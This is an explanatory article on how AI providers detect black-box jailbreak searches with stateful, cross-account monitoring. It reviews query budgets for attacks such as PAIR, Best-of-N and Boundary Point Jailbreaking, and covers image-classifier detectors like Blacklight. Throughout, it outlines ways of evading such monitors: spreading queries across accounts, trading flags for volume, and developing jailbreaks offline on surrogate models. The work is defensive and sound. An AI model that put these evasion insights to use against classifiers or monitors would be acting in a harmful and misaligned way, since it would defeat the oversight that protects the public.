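# Detecting and limiting repeated queries as a defence against black-box jailbreak search

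## What does a jailbreak search look like to the provider?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to answer a request its safeguards should block, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. People have written jailbreaks by hand since the first chatbots came out, but a computer program can also search for one by sending a prompt, recording the result, changing the prompt and trying again until something works. Because such a jailbreak search can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, the company that runs the model can look for signs of a search as well as check each prompt for harmful content. It can keep a record of past queries, link similar ones, limit how many queries a customer sends, ban accounts and patch jailbreaks that are discovered.

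The attacker has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs to a model and look at its outputs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves) on their own servers. Without the weights, an attacker can't calculate which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to answering. They have to find out by trying different prompts, and the provider receives each one and can keep it.

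How long a search is worth running depends on what it would find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests. A narrower jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then reuse it for many questions, so a long search may well be worthwhile.

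### Safety classifiers and flagged queries

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Several also run a safety classifier, a separate model that examines a prompt or an answer and decides whether to block it. A query that the classifier marks as a violation is called a flagged query. The customer usually learns of the flag only by getting no answer.

Anthropic has published more than most providers about how its version works. Its first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and each could miss something that was clear when the prompt and answer were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing it. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange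 and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. In a trial on Anthropic's real traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, so flags should be rare for an ordinary customer. The previous generation flagged 0.38%.

Anthropic describes its classifiers as one of several layers, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. These layers seem to work well against ready-made jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report that the random set alone contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where "universal" meant a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable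 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of those jailbreaks were fixed in advance. The group deliberately left out what it calls dynamic methods, which query a live target repeatedly and adapt to its responses. So the leaderboard is evidence that the best-defended models resist a large stock of ready-made prompts, which gives attackers a reason to search for new ones, but it doesn't show how those models would fare against a search.

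### Stateless and stateful defences

An exchange classifier has access to the whole of the current conversation, but not to earlier conversations or to those that other accounts are having at the same time. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that most deployed defences share this limit, and they define it formally.

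Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ be the queries in the order they arrive, and let a verdict of 1 mean "reject" and 0 mean "allow". A stateless classifier computes $C(x_t)$ from the current query alone. A stateful classifier computes $C_s(x_t, S_{t-1})$, where the state $S_{t-1}$ is whatever the provider has kept from the queries before $x_t$. The provider starts with an empty state $S_0$ and updates it after each query by a rule $U$ of its choosing, so that $S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t)$. The state could be anything from a complete log of past prompts to a count of flags.

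In a hypothetical case, someone sends five rewordings of one prohibited request. A stateless classifier catches the first four and misses the fifth. A stateful classifier runs the same check but also rejects any query that resembles at least three earlier flagged ones, so it can catch the fifth.

| Query | Stateless verdict $C(x_t)$ | Similar flagged queries in $S_{t-1}$ | Stateful verdict $C_s(x_t, S_{t-1})$ |
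|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 (reject) | 0 | 1 (reject) |
| $x_2$ | 1 (reject) | 1 | 1 (reject) |
| $x_3$ | 1 (reject) | 2 | 1 (reject) |
| $x_4$ | 1 (reject) | 3 | 1 (reject) |
| $x_5$ | 0 (allow) | 4 | 1 (reject) |

The stateless verdict on $x_5$ would be the same if $x_5$ were the first query the provider had ever received. Four failed attempts at the same thing are strong evidence about the fifth, but $C(x_5)$ doesn't take them into account. The stateful rule does, and blocks the query. The attacker then gets five rejections in a row and can't tell that the fifth wording was better than the first four. A search can only make progress if better and worse attempts get different responses, so removing that difference may hurt the search more than the loss of a single prompt.

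The rule would also reject $x_5$ if it came from a student with an innocent question on the same subject. Sabolić and colleagues point out that ordinary users of language models often send similar requests, so similarity alone can't identify an attack. They also note that attackers can reword text freely, so a defence has to compare prompts by their meaning.

How well a stateful defence works depends largely on whose queries go into the state. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early defence of this kind for image classifiers, which keeps a separate history for each account. If the five queries in the table came from five different accounts, the third column would be zero in every row, and such a defence would let $x_5$ through, as the stateless one did. For this reason, Sabolić and colleagues argue that the state has to cover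 the traffic of all users.

OpenAI already uses account-level memory, though. According to its help pages, a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems identify as potentially risky can trigger extra checks. These checks may temporarily run on every request the account makes to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. This fits the definition of a stateful defence because the account's earlier requests affect how new ones are handled.

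### What the main searches needed

Searches differ in how much information they get from each query and in how many queries they send. A search that gets little information from each query generally has to send more of them.

After each attempt, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) received the target model's complete reply and a judge's verdict on whether the jailbreak had worked. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, capped it at 90 queries per request. Successful jailbreaks took an average of 10 queries against the open model Vicuna, about 24 against GPT-4 and 56 against Llama-2. These averages make PAIR look slightly more efficient than it was, because they exclude failures. It succeeded on 48% of requests with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.

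Best-of-N, from 2024, needed only to know whether an attempt had worked. It sent up to 10,000 variants of the same request and stopped at the first success. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured an attack success rate (the share of requests for which the attacker succeeds within the budget) of 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A budget of 100 variants was enough for 41%, while asking once in plain words worked 0.6% of the time. Across many models the success rate grew with the number of queries $N$ roughly according to a power law,

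$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that the researchers fitted for each model. From the first 1,000 text queries they could predict the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For a method like this, volume is almost the whole story, and anything that holds $N$ down holds the success rate down with it.

The models in both papers are long out of date, and the methods mainly had to overcome the models' own safety training. A separate classifier is harder to search against, because a blocked query returns no reply to learn from. The attacker learns only whether the query was flagged. A strong classifier flags nearly every early attempt, so it is very hard to tell a slightly better prompt from a slightly worse one.

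In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a search that works with that one bit. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes runs against two deployed systems in November 2025. The run against Claude Sonnet 4.5's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. The run against the classifier that screened prompts for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and cost $210. Both produced universal jailbreaks. On biological misuse questions that the search had not used, the average score for harmful detail rose from zero to 25.5% with Anthropic's system and 75.6% with OpenAI's, counting only the attempts that drew an answer. Simple follow-up prompting raised the Anthropic figure to 68%. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had got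 this far against their classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

The number of queries depends heavily on the strength of the classifier. The same search finished in 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier, which was a small general-purpose model with written instructions to block harmful prompts.

The sums are small, at a twentieth of a cent per query or less, but they cover only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and the UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The sums also leave out the price of replacing banned accounts, because there were no bans. In a note on the OpenAI test, the researchers state that they used accounts exempt from enforcement, and that on standard accounts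 the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. Their result therefore shows that the classifiers themselves failed, but not how far an ordinary customer would have got, since bans could have made the search much more expensive.

Davies and colleagues doubt that any defence that judges one interaction at a time can fully prevent such a search. They recommend adding "batch-level monitoring", a stateful defence that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. They based this advice on how often their own search was flagged and did not build such a monitor, but Sabolić and colleagues have since found that the unmodified search fails against a monitor of this type.

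### Volume, similarity and flags

A provider that keeps its logs can look for three traces of a search.

Query volume is the easiest signal to measure and to disguise. A single account that sends 660,000 queries should stand out, but if the search is spread over a thousand accounts, each sends only 660, which could pass for the work of a busy software developer. PAIR needs only a few dozen queries per success, so its volume is barely noticeable.

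Each attempt in a search revises an earlier one, so the queries resemble each other far more than a random sample of traffic would. Chen and colleagues built their image defence on this regularity. For language models, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already denied, and calls high similarity among rejected prompts "a strong indicator of iterative jailbreak attempts". The rejection matters because plenty of people ask nearly the same harmless thing, but far fewer have reason to send twenty versions of something the system keeps refusing.

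Flags are probably the clearest sign of a search, because ordinary use produces so few. At the two flag rates Anthropic has published, 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 flags with the newer classifiers and 2,500 with the older ones. Davies and colleagues say only that their search drew "a large number" of flags. On the cautious assumption that the classifier flagged one query in ten, the search would have drawn 66,000, about 26 times the higher ordinary figure. Splitting the search among accounts hides flags less well than it hides query volume. On the same assumption, each of the thousand accounts would collect 66 flags, compared with two or three at most for an ordinary account with as many queries.

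Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers were wrong to measure an attack by its total queries, since a flagged query can lead to throttling or a suspended account, while an unflagged one costs the attacker only the query fee. They designed attacks that drew between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags, though some needed many more queries in total. An attacker can thus reduce flags by sending more queries, or the reverse, and a provider that monitors only flags or only query volume gives attackers a reason to do so.

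### The search the provider never receives

All three traces depend on the attacker sending the search queries to the provider. In offline surrogate optimisation, the attacker instead develops the jailbreak on a model they control, typically one whose weights anyone can download, and tries only the finished jailbreak on the target.

A provider may see almost none of a search that uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an older method. It requires a model's weights, so the attacker has to run it on their own copy. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, it made around 256,000 queries per request, a search on the scale of the institute's. If an attacker ran it against an open model and then sent the result to a commercial one, the commercial provider would receive a single prompt, with no unusual query volume and no similar earlier prompts to match it against. The provider might see one flag if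 the attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues conceded this from the start. They divided black-box attacks into query-based attacks and "zero-query" attacks, which are prepared entirely offline, and wrote that monitoring the sequence of queries "by definition" cannot detect the second kind. They therefore combined the monitor with a separate defence that makes the classifier harder to fool with attacks developed elsewhere.

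When a jailbreak developed on another model arrives as $x_t$, $S_{t-1}$ may hold millions of queries from other people, but it holds none from the search that produced the jailbreak. The stateful classifier then has no relevant information except $x_t$, so its verdict can be no better informed than a stateless classifier's. Memory helps only with the part of the search that the attacker must still run on the target, and that part shrinks as attacks transfer better between models.

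## How do detectors for image classifiers recognise an attack in progress?

Stateful detection began with image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An attack on such a classifier resembles a jailbreak search but is easier to describe exactly, because the difference between two pictures is simple to measure. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an adversarial example, a version that the classifier labels as something else even though a person would hardly notice the changes.

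Let $x$ be the original picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $f(x)$ be the label the classifier gives it. The attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and looks for a picture $x'$ such that

$$f(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The second condition means no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In their 2019 tests, Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, a twentieth of the full range.

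### Why the queries are near-copies

An attacker with only black-box access to an image classifier has to learn which changes help by sending altered pictures and recording the labels that come back. A jailbreak search relies on the same kind of trial and error.

One well-known attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps while keeping that label. A single label carries little information, so to estimate the best direction for each step, the attack sends many slightly different versions of the current picture and counts how many still get the wrong label. With the usual settings, this takes about 200 queries per step, and the versions differ only by random noise of around a thousandth of the pixel range. The Boundary Attack instead makes small random moves along the border between the two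 labels and gradually approaches the original.

More varied queries would be less conspicuous but also less useful, since the label of a very different picture reveals little about how to change the current one. A successful attack must also end within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture. Any two pictures that close to the original are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so the attack's last queries have to be near-copies. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen photographs.

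All of this assumes that the attacker wants one particular picture misclassified. The classifier that Chen and colleagues tested was right 92% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any mistake could expect to find one after about 13 ordinary pictures. A detector that looks for near-copies would not flag those pictures, because they would not resemble each other.

### The 2019 detector, step by step

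The detector that Chen and colleagues built first turns each incoming picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, does the conversion. The researchers trained it on pairs of pictures. In some pairs the second picture was an altered copy of the first, for example rotated, shifted or brightened, and in others the two pictures were unrelated. Training minimised

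$$L = \lVert e_i - e_p \rVert^2 + \max\left(0,\ m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert^2\right),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the embeddings of a picture and its altered copy, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the embeddings of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them reaches a margin $m$, after which it has no further effect.

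Comparing embeddings is less simple than comparing pixels, but it is harder to evade with a trivial edit. Shifting a picture slightly to one side changes many pixel values at once, so a pixel comparison would treat the shifted copy as a new picture. Embeddings also take less space. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and each has 3,072 pixel values but an embedding of only 256 numbers. Storing embeddings also means the provider doesn't have to keep its customers' pictures.

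The detector adds each embedding to a history for the customer's account, which is the state $S_{t-1}$ in the notation of the previous section. When a new picture $x_t$ arrives, it finds the 50 embeddings in the history that are closest to the new one and averages their distances:

$$\bar{D}(x_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert E(x_t) - E(x_{(j)}) \rVert, \qquad k = 50.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest earlier picture. If the average falls below a threshold $\tau$, the detector flags the query as part of an attack. The provider then closes the account, and the detector clears the history. The provider can close the account immediately, or wait for a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which one was flagged.

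The number of neighbours to average over, $k$, is a compromise. The detector can't flag anything until it has stored $k$ pictures, so a small $k$ catches attacks sooner. A larger $k$ allows a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, which forces an attacker to spread their queries further apart. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because they found that this benefit levelled off at around that number.

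Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold by its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate queries wrongly flagged. They chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training set if all of it arrived as queries in random order. If that rate held in use, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures could expect about one false alarm, which may be too many for a system that closes accounts. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate. The training pictures are also unrelated to each other, so the 0.1% doesn't cover customers who legitimately send many similar ones.

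### One detection per 51 queries

Chen and colleagues ran two attacks, NES and the Boundary Attack, until they succeeded, and counted how often the detector flagged each one. Both succeeded every time. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and was flagged 6,377 times, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and was flagged 288 times. Each detection would close an account, so they treated these counts as the number of accounts an attacker would need to produce one adversarial example.

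NES was not much easier to detect, though it looks that way. The detector clears its history after each detection, so it has to collect another 50 pictures and can flag the 51st at the earliest. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applied the same detector to attacks that make a classifier do a different job, and worked out the general limit. If the detector has to collect $k$ pictures first, $Q$ queries can produce at most $Q/(k+1)$ detections, rounded down. With $k = 3$, for example, ten queries can produce at most two detections.

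For $k = 50$, the limits are 325,200 / 51 ≈ 6,376 for NES and 14,720 / 51 ≈ 288 for the Boundary Attack. Both reported counts match these limits, allowing for rounded averages, so the detector fired at almost every opportunity against both attacks. NES drew 22 times as many detections only because it sent 22 times as many queries. The counts also depend on $k$. With 20 neighbours instead of 50, a detector that still fired at every opportunity would have flagged the same Boundary Attack about 700 times.

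Attacks designed to evade the detector did better. When Chen and colleagues disguised each query, their most successful version of NES produced an adversarial example in 76% of attempts and was detected 97 times on average, or once per 138 queries. The encoder was important against this attack, which a detector that compared raw pixels caught only 12 times. Against milder disguises, the two detectors did equally well. The researchers had designed their detector for services that return only a label, and found that a version of NES could evade it when the service also returned the classifier's confidence in each label.

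### Blacklight: one memory for all users

A detector that closes accounts offers less protection the easier it is for attackers to replace them. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker could always get another account. Their detector, Blacklight, compares each image with those from all users and rejects any that match, whichever account they come from.

Comparing every query with everyone else's is expensive. On an ordinary server, Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which it makes as follows:

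1. It rounds each pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the pixel values out in a single line and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. It puts each run through a one-way hash, a function that turns data into a number from which nobody can feasibly work back to the data. Identical runs give identical hashes, while any difference gives an unrelated one. A secret random value goes into every hash, so an attacker can't calculate the hashes in advance.
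4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.

If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query.

A pixel value belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so changing one value replaces, on average, fewer than one of the 50 hashes. A near-copy therefore keeps most of the original's hashes, while unrelated pictures share almost none. With the threshold at 25, Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the test pictures.

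Looking up a hash takes about the same time however many fingerprints are stored, and a million fingerprints fit in roughly 2 GB. Blacklight can therefore keep them after a detection and clear them only about once a day. Li and colleagues calculated that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack they tried.

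The Blacklight paper tested five attacks on four image datasets. The attacks were the Boundary Attack, two faster methods called ECO and HopSkipJump, and two versions of NES, one of which received the classifier's confidence scores. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 6 queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. The paper also tested the 2019 detector against the same attacks on CIFAR-10.

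| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Median queries with no defence | Queries before first detection (2019 detector / Blacklight) | Share of attack queries detected (2019 / Blacklight) | Attack success rate (2019 / Blacklight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1,961 | 52 / 2 | 1.8% / 98.4% | 97% / 0% |
| NES, labels only | 6,447 | 52 / 2 | 1.3% / 98.4% | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary | 2,076 | 54 / 28 | 1.0% / 68.8% | 82% / 0% |
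| ECO | 760 | 53 / 2 | 1.8% / 99.6% | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 957 | 52 / 6 | 1.7% / 96.4% | 100% / 0% |

The 2019 detector again caught a low share of queries because it clears its history, which limits it to detecting at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. The attacker still got answers to at least 98% of their queries, which was nearly always enough for the attack to succeed. Blacklight withheld most of the answers, and no attack against it succeeded within 100,000 queries.

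The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2019 detector, because Li and colleagues gave the attacker unlimited accounts, while Chen and colleagues had assumed that each account costs something. Under that assumption, an attack that succeeds but uses up 288 accounts could still be a good result for the provider. The table does show that the 2019 detector has almost no effect once accounts are free. The CIFAR-10 results are the most convincing for Blacklight. On the other datasets, several attacks finished within 100,000 queries less than half the time even with no defence, so a 0% success rate means less there.

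To anticipate attacks that need far fewer queries, Li and colleagues also removed queries from the logs of real attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected between 89% and 100% of attacks, depending on the attack method. With 10 left, it detected between 31% (for the labels-only version of NES) and 100% (for ECO). A detector that looks for near-copies needs at least two closely matching queries, and an attacker who sends fewer queries is less likely to produce such a pair.

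### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Every detector of this kind has a threshold, and loosening it catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) worked out how the detection rate $\alpha^{det}$, the probability that the detector flags an attack query, is related to the false-positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$.

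They begin with a simplified model, which is easiest to follow for a picture with a single pixel value. Natural pictures cluster around whole numbers, and the detector rounds each picture to the nearest whole number. Two pictures match if they round to the same one. The attacker takes a natural picture and adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$, so $\beta$ measures how far apart the attack queries are. In this case

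$$\alpha^{det} \le 1 - \left(2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)\left(1 - \alpha^{fp}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first bracket is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5, which is enough to push a picture at the centre of its cluster over to the next whole number.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate can be as high as 95% if the attack queries are close together ($\beta = 0.25$), but it can't exceed 38% if $\beta = 1$. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% would raise that 38% limit only to 44%.

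The general version covers any detector that converts pictures into features and flags a query whose features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier one. Let $H(x)$ be the features of picture $x$. Hooda and colleagues assume that $H$ roughly preserves distances, in the sense that for any two pictures

$$K_L \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \le \lVert H(x_1) - H(x_2) \rVert \le K_U \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert.$$

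$K_L$ and $K_U$ are the least and the most that $H$ can stretch a distance. Let $\delta$ be the noise the attacker adds, again with standard deviation $\beta$ for each pixel value, let $d$ be the number of pixel values, and let $M_D$ be the average distance between two natural pictures.

The proof has three steps. First, the detector can match the attack query $x + \delta$ to $x$ only if the noise is small enough, at most $\tau / K_L$ in length. Second, two natural pictures less than $\tau / K_U$ apart always set off a false alarm, so a low false-positive rate rules out a large $\tau$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into $\tau \le K_U M_D / (1 - \alpha^{fp})$. Putting the two together, the detector can't match noise longer than

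$$R = \frac{K_U M_D}{K_L\,(1-\alpha^{fp})},$$

so the detection rate has the ceiling

$$\alpha^{det} \le P\big[\lVert \delta \rVert \le R\big] = \frac{\gamma\big(d/2,\ R^2/(2\beta^2)\big)}{\Gamma(d/2)}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Together they give the probability that a random noise vector in $d$ dimensions has at most a given length. The ceiling on detection rises if the provider tolerates more false positives or if natural pictures are further apart, and it falls as the attacker spreads their queries out.

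I would read this as a statement about direction more than size, because the bound is loose for realistic attacks.

Random noise of this kind has a typical length of about $\beta\sqrt{d}$, and the ceiling on detection stays close to 100% until that length approaches the distance between unrelated pictures. Real attack queries are much closer together than unrelated pictures are. The formula therefore allows near-perfect detection of near-copies at a low false-positive rate, but it does not guarantee that a particular detector achieves this.

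The false-positive rate in the proof also applies to a single pair of pictures, whereas a detector like Blacklight compares each query with every picture in its store. If two unrelated pictures matched by chance one time in a million, a new picture would have about a 63% chance of matching something in a store of a million. Sharing one store among all users prevents attackers from avoiding detection by spreading queries across accounts, but it requires a much stricter standard for what counts as a match.

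Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off on Blacklight and on PIHA, a similar detector with a different kind of hash, using up to a million pictures from each of two collections. At every threshold, more detection meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as $\beta$ grew. Spreading the queries out also weakened the attack, because the directions estimated from widely spaced queries were less accurate and did less to mislead the classifier.

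### Detectors that use more than similarity

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who adapted to the defence could raise their success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against four stateful detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design.

A later paper, *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tries to improve the comparison itself. It further trains the image encoder of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture, including versions made to fool the encoder. The resulting detector caught seven kinds of attack within five queries more than 99% of the time on average. When it finds a match, it can return the stored answer to the earlier picture instead of rejecting the query. The attacker then learns nothing new, and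 a false positive does less harm because an innocent user probably still gets the right label.

Other detectors examine more of the query sequence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack forms a tree because the attacker submits batches of variations on one picture after another, while ordinary queries form no regular pattern. Adaptive attacks of the kind that had defeated the earlier detectors succeeded 4.08% of the time against this one, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. The reported false-positive rate was 0.04%.

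Similarity between queries is a weaker signal when small changes aren't possible. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) studied classifiers that detect malicious software from features such as which system functions a program calls. A program either calls a function or doesn't, so an attacker can't change that feature by 0.05 as they could a pixel. They found that detectors relying on similarity or on unusual inputs worked much less well here, and that combining several signals cut the success of attacks by more than 80%. Text is closer to this case than to images, since a prompt also changes by whole words or characters.

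### The pattern of outputs over time

A security camera sends a classifier thousands of nearly identical images for legitimate reasons. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a way to tell such a camera from an attacker. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence tends to drift as the attack proceeds. The confidence scores for camera images should show no such trend.

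The detector first collects sequences of similar pictures, using random samples of each picture and a secret random value to make the comparison harder to predict. Once a sequence contains at least 15 pictures, the detector takes the label that the classifier gave the first one and lists the classifier's confidence in that label for every picture in the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a statistical test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. If a pattern that strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time, the detector flags the sequence. The provider can do this even if customers receive only labels, because it has the confidence scores itself.

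The second phase lets the first be less strict, since it can clear innocent sequences afterwards. Lee and colleagues hid the opening 50 queries of attacks among ordinary pictures and camera stills, and compared their detector with Blacklight at its default settings and after tuning for accuracy. These are the averages over five attacks:

| Detector | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, ImageNet | False-positive rate, ImageNet |
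|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The false-positive rates are hard to compare with the 0.1% and 0.04% of other detectors. For this test, Lee and colleagues define them as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, and the true-positive rate as the share that belonged to an attack. These shares must add up to 1, but in the table they often don't, so at least one definition must be wrong. The innocent pictures also included 2,000 camera stills alongside 5,000 unrelated pictures, a far higher proportion of look-alikes than most services would receive.

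In a second test, with clearer definitions, Lee and colleagues made 100 sequences of 50 pictures for each of four types: attacks, unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and camera stills. On both collections, the two-phase detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 harmless sequences. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight with its default settings also caught every attack, but it flagged 97 of the 100 noisy sequences and all 100 camera sequences. Tuning removed these false alarms but cut the number of attacks it caught to 53. This is good evidence that the outputs carry information that similarity alone does not.

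The evidence on adaptive attackers is weaker. None of the adaptive attacks that Lee and colleagues ran got past the first phase within 50,000 queries, but these attacks may have been easier to stop than those run by Feng and colleagues. In the same test, they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded only 35% to 55% of the time on ImageNet, whereas Feng and colleagues' attacks had succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

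Collecting the extra information also delays detection. The two-phase detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while Blacklight needed 2 to 6 in most of its own tests. The delay hardly matters against an image attack that needs hundreds or thousands of queries, but it would matter against a search as short as PAIR. PAIR's successful jailbreaks of Vicuna took 10 queries on average, and a sequence of 10 never reaches the detector's second phase.

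## How can a provider link related prompts across many accounts?

Image detectors detect an attack by finding queries that are near-copies of each other. To do the same for a language model, a provider needs a cross-account monitor, a stateful defence that groups related prompts from different accounts and evaluates each group as a whole. Text makes this harder in three ways.

An attacker can reword a prompt freely. "How do I reset a router?" and "My Wi-Fi box has frozen, what now?" ask for nearly the same thing but share no words, so Blacklight's hashes would never match them. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the limit $\varepsilon$ that keeps an image attack's last queries close together, because the attacker only needs the model to answer, whatever the prompt looks like. A provider can compare prompts by meaning, but this is much less exact than measuring the distance between two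 images.

Honest users also send similar prompts from many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used a million real chat messages to study how a provider might detect someone copying a model by collecting its answers to many prompts. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Khilar concludes that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. In 79–80% of weeks, one of Khilar's detectors flagged simulated customers who were only testing a model on a standard set of maths questions, and it flagged real copying equally often. Jailbreak searches should be somewhat easier to distinguish from ordinary use because their prompts ask for something prohibited,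 but the provider still has to judge what a group is doing as well as find it.

Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, and Khilar cites an Anthropic figure of about 24,000 accounts. Payment or network data may link some of these accounts. Without such data, the provider has only the prompts, and Khilar proves that some campaigns are then undetectable.

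### From a single score to a judgement on the group

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a cross-account monitor for live traffic. They designed it to catch cyberattacks that an attacker splits into small tasks and gives to AI agents under different accounts. In a related case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers with about thirty targets gave Claude Code a series of innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

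The monitor handles each request $x_t$ in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads one conversation at a time, gives the request a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and the conversation so far into an embedding $e_t$.
3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre of every existing cluster of requests, and either adds the request to the nearest cluster or opens a new one.
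4. It stores the request and its score in that cluster's buffer, drops exact duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion.
5. If enough evidence has gathered, a second language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. Otherwise the request goes through.

The routing rule in step 3 picks the cluster whose centre $c_j$ has the highest similarity to the new embedding,

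$$j^\star = \arg\max_{j}\,(c_j \cdot e_t).$$

Here $j$ runs over the $M_t$ clusters that exist so far, and the product $c_j \cdot e_t$ increases with the similarity of the two embeddings. If the highest similarity is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{route}}$, the monitor creates a new cluster with $e_t$ as its centre. Otherwise, it adds the request to cluster $j^\star$ and moves that cluster's centre slightly towards $e_t$. The monitor also merges clusters that keep attracting the same requests.

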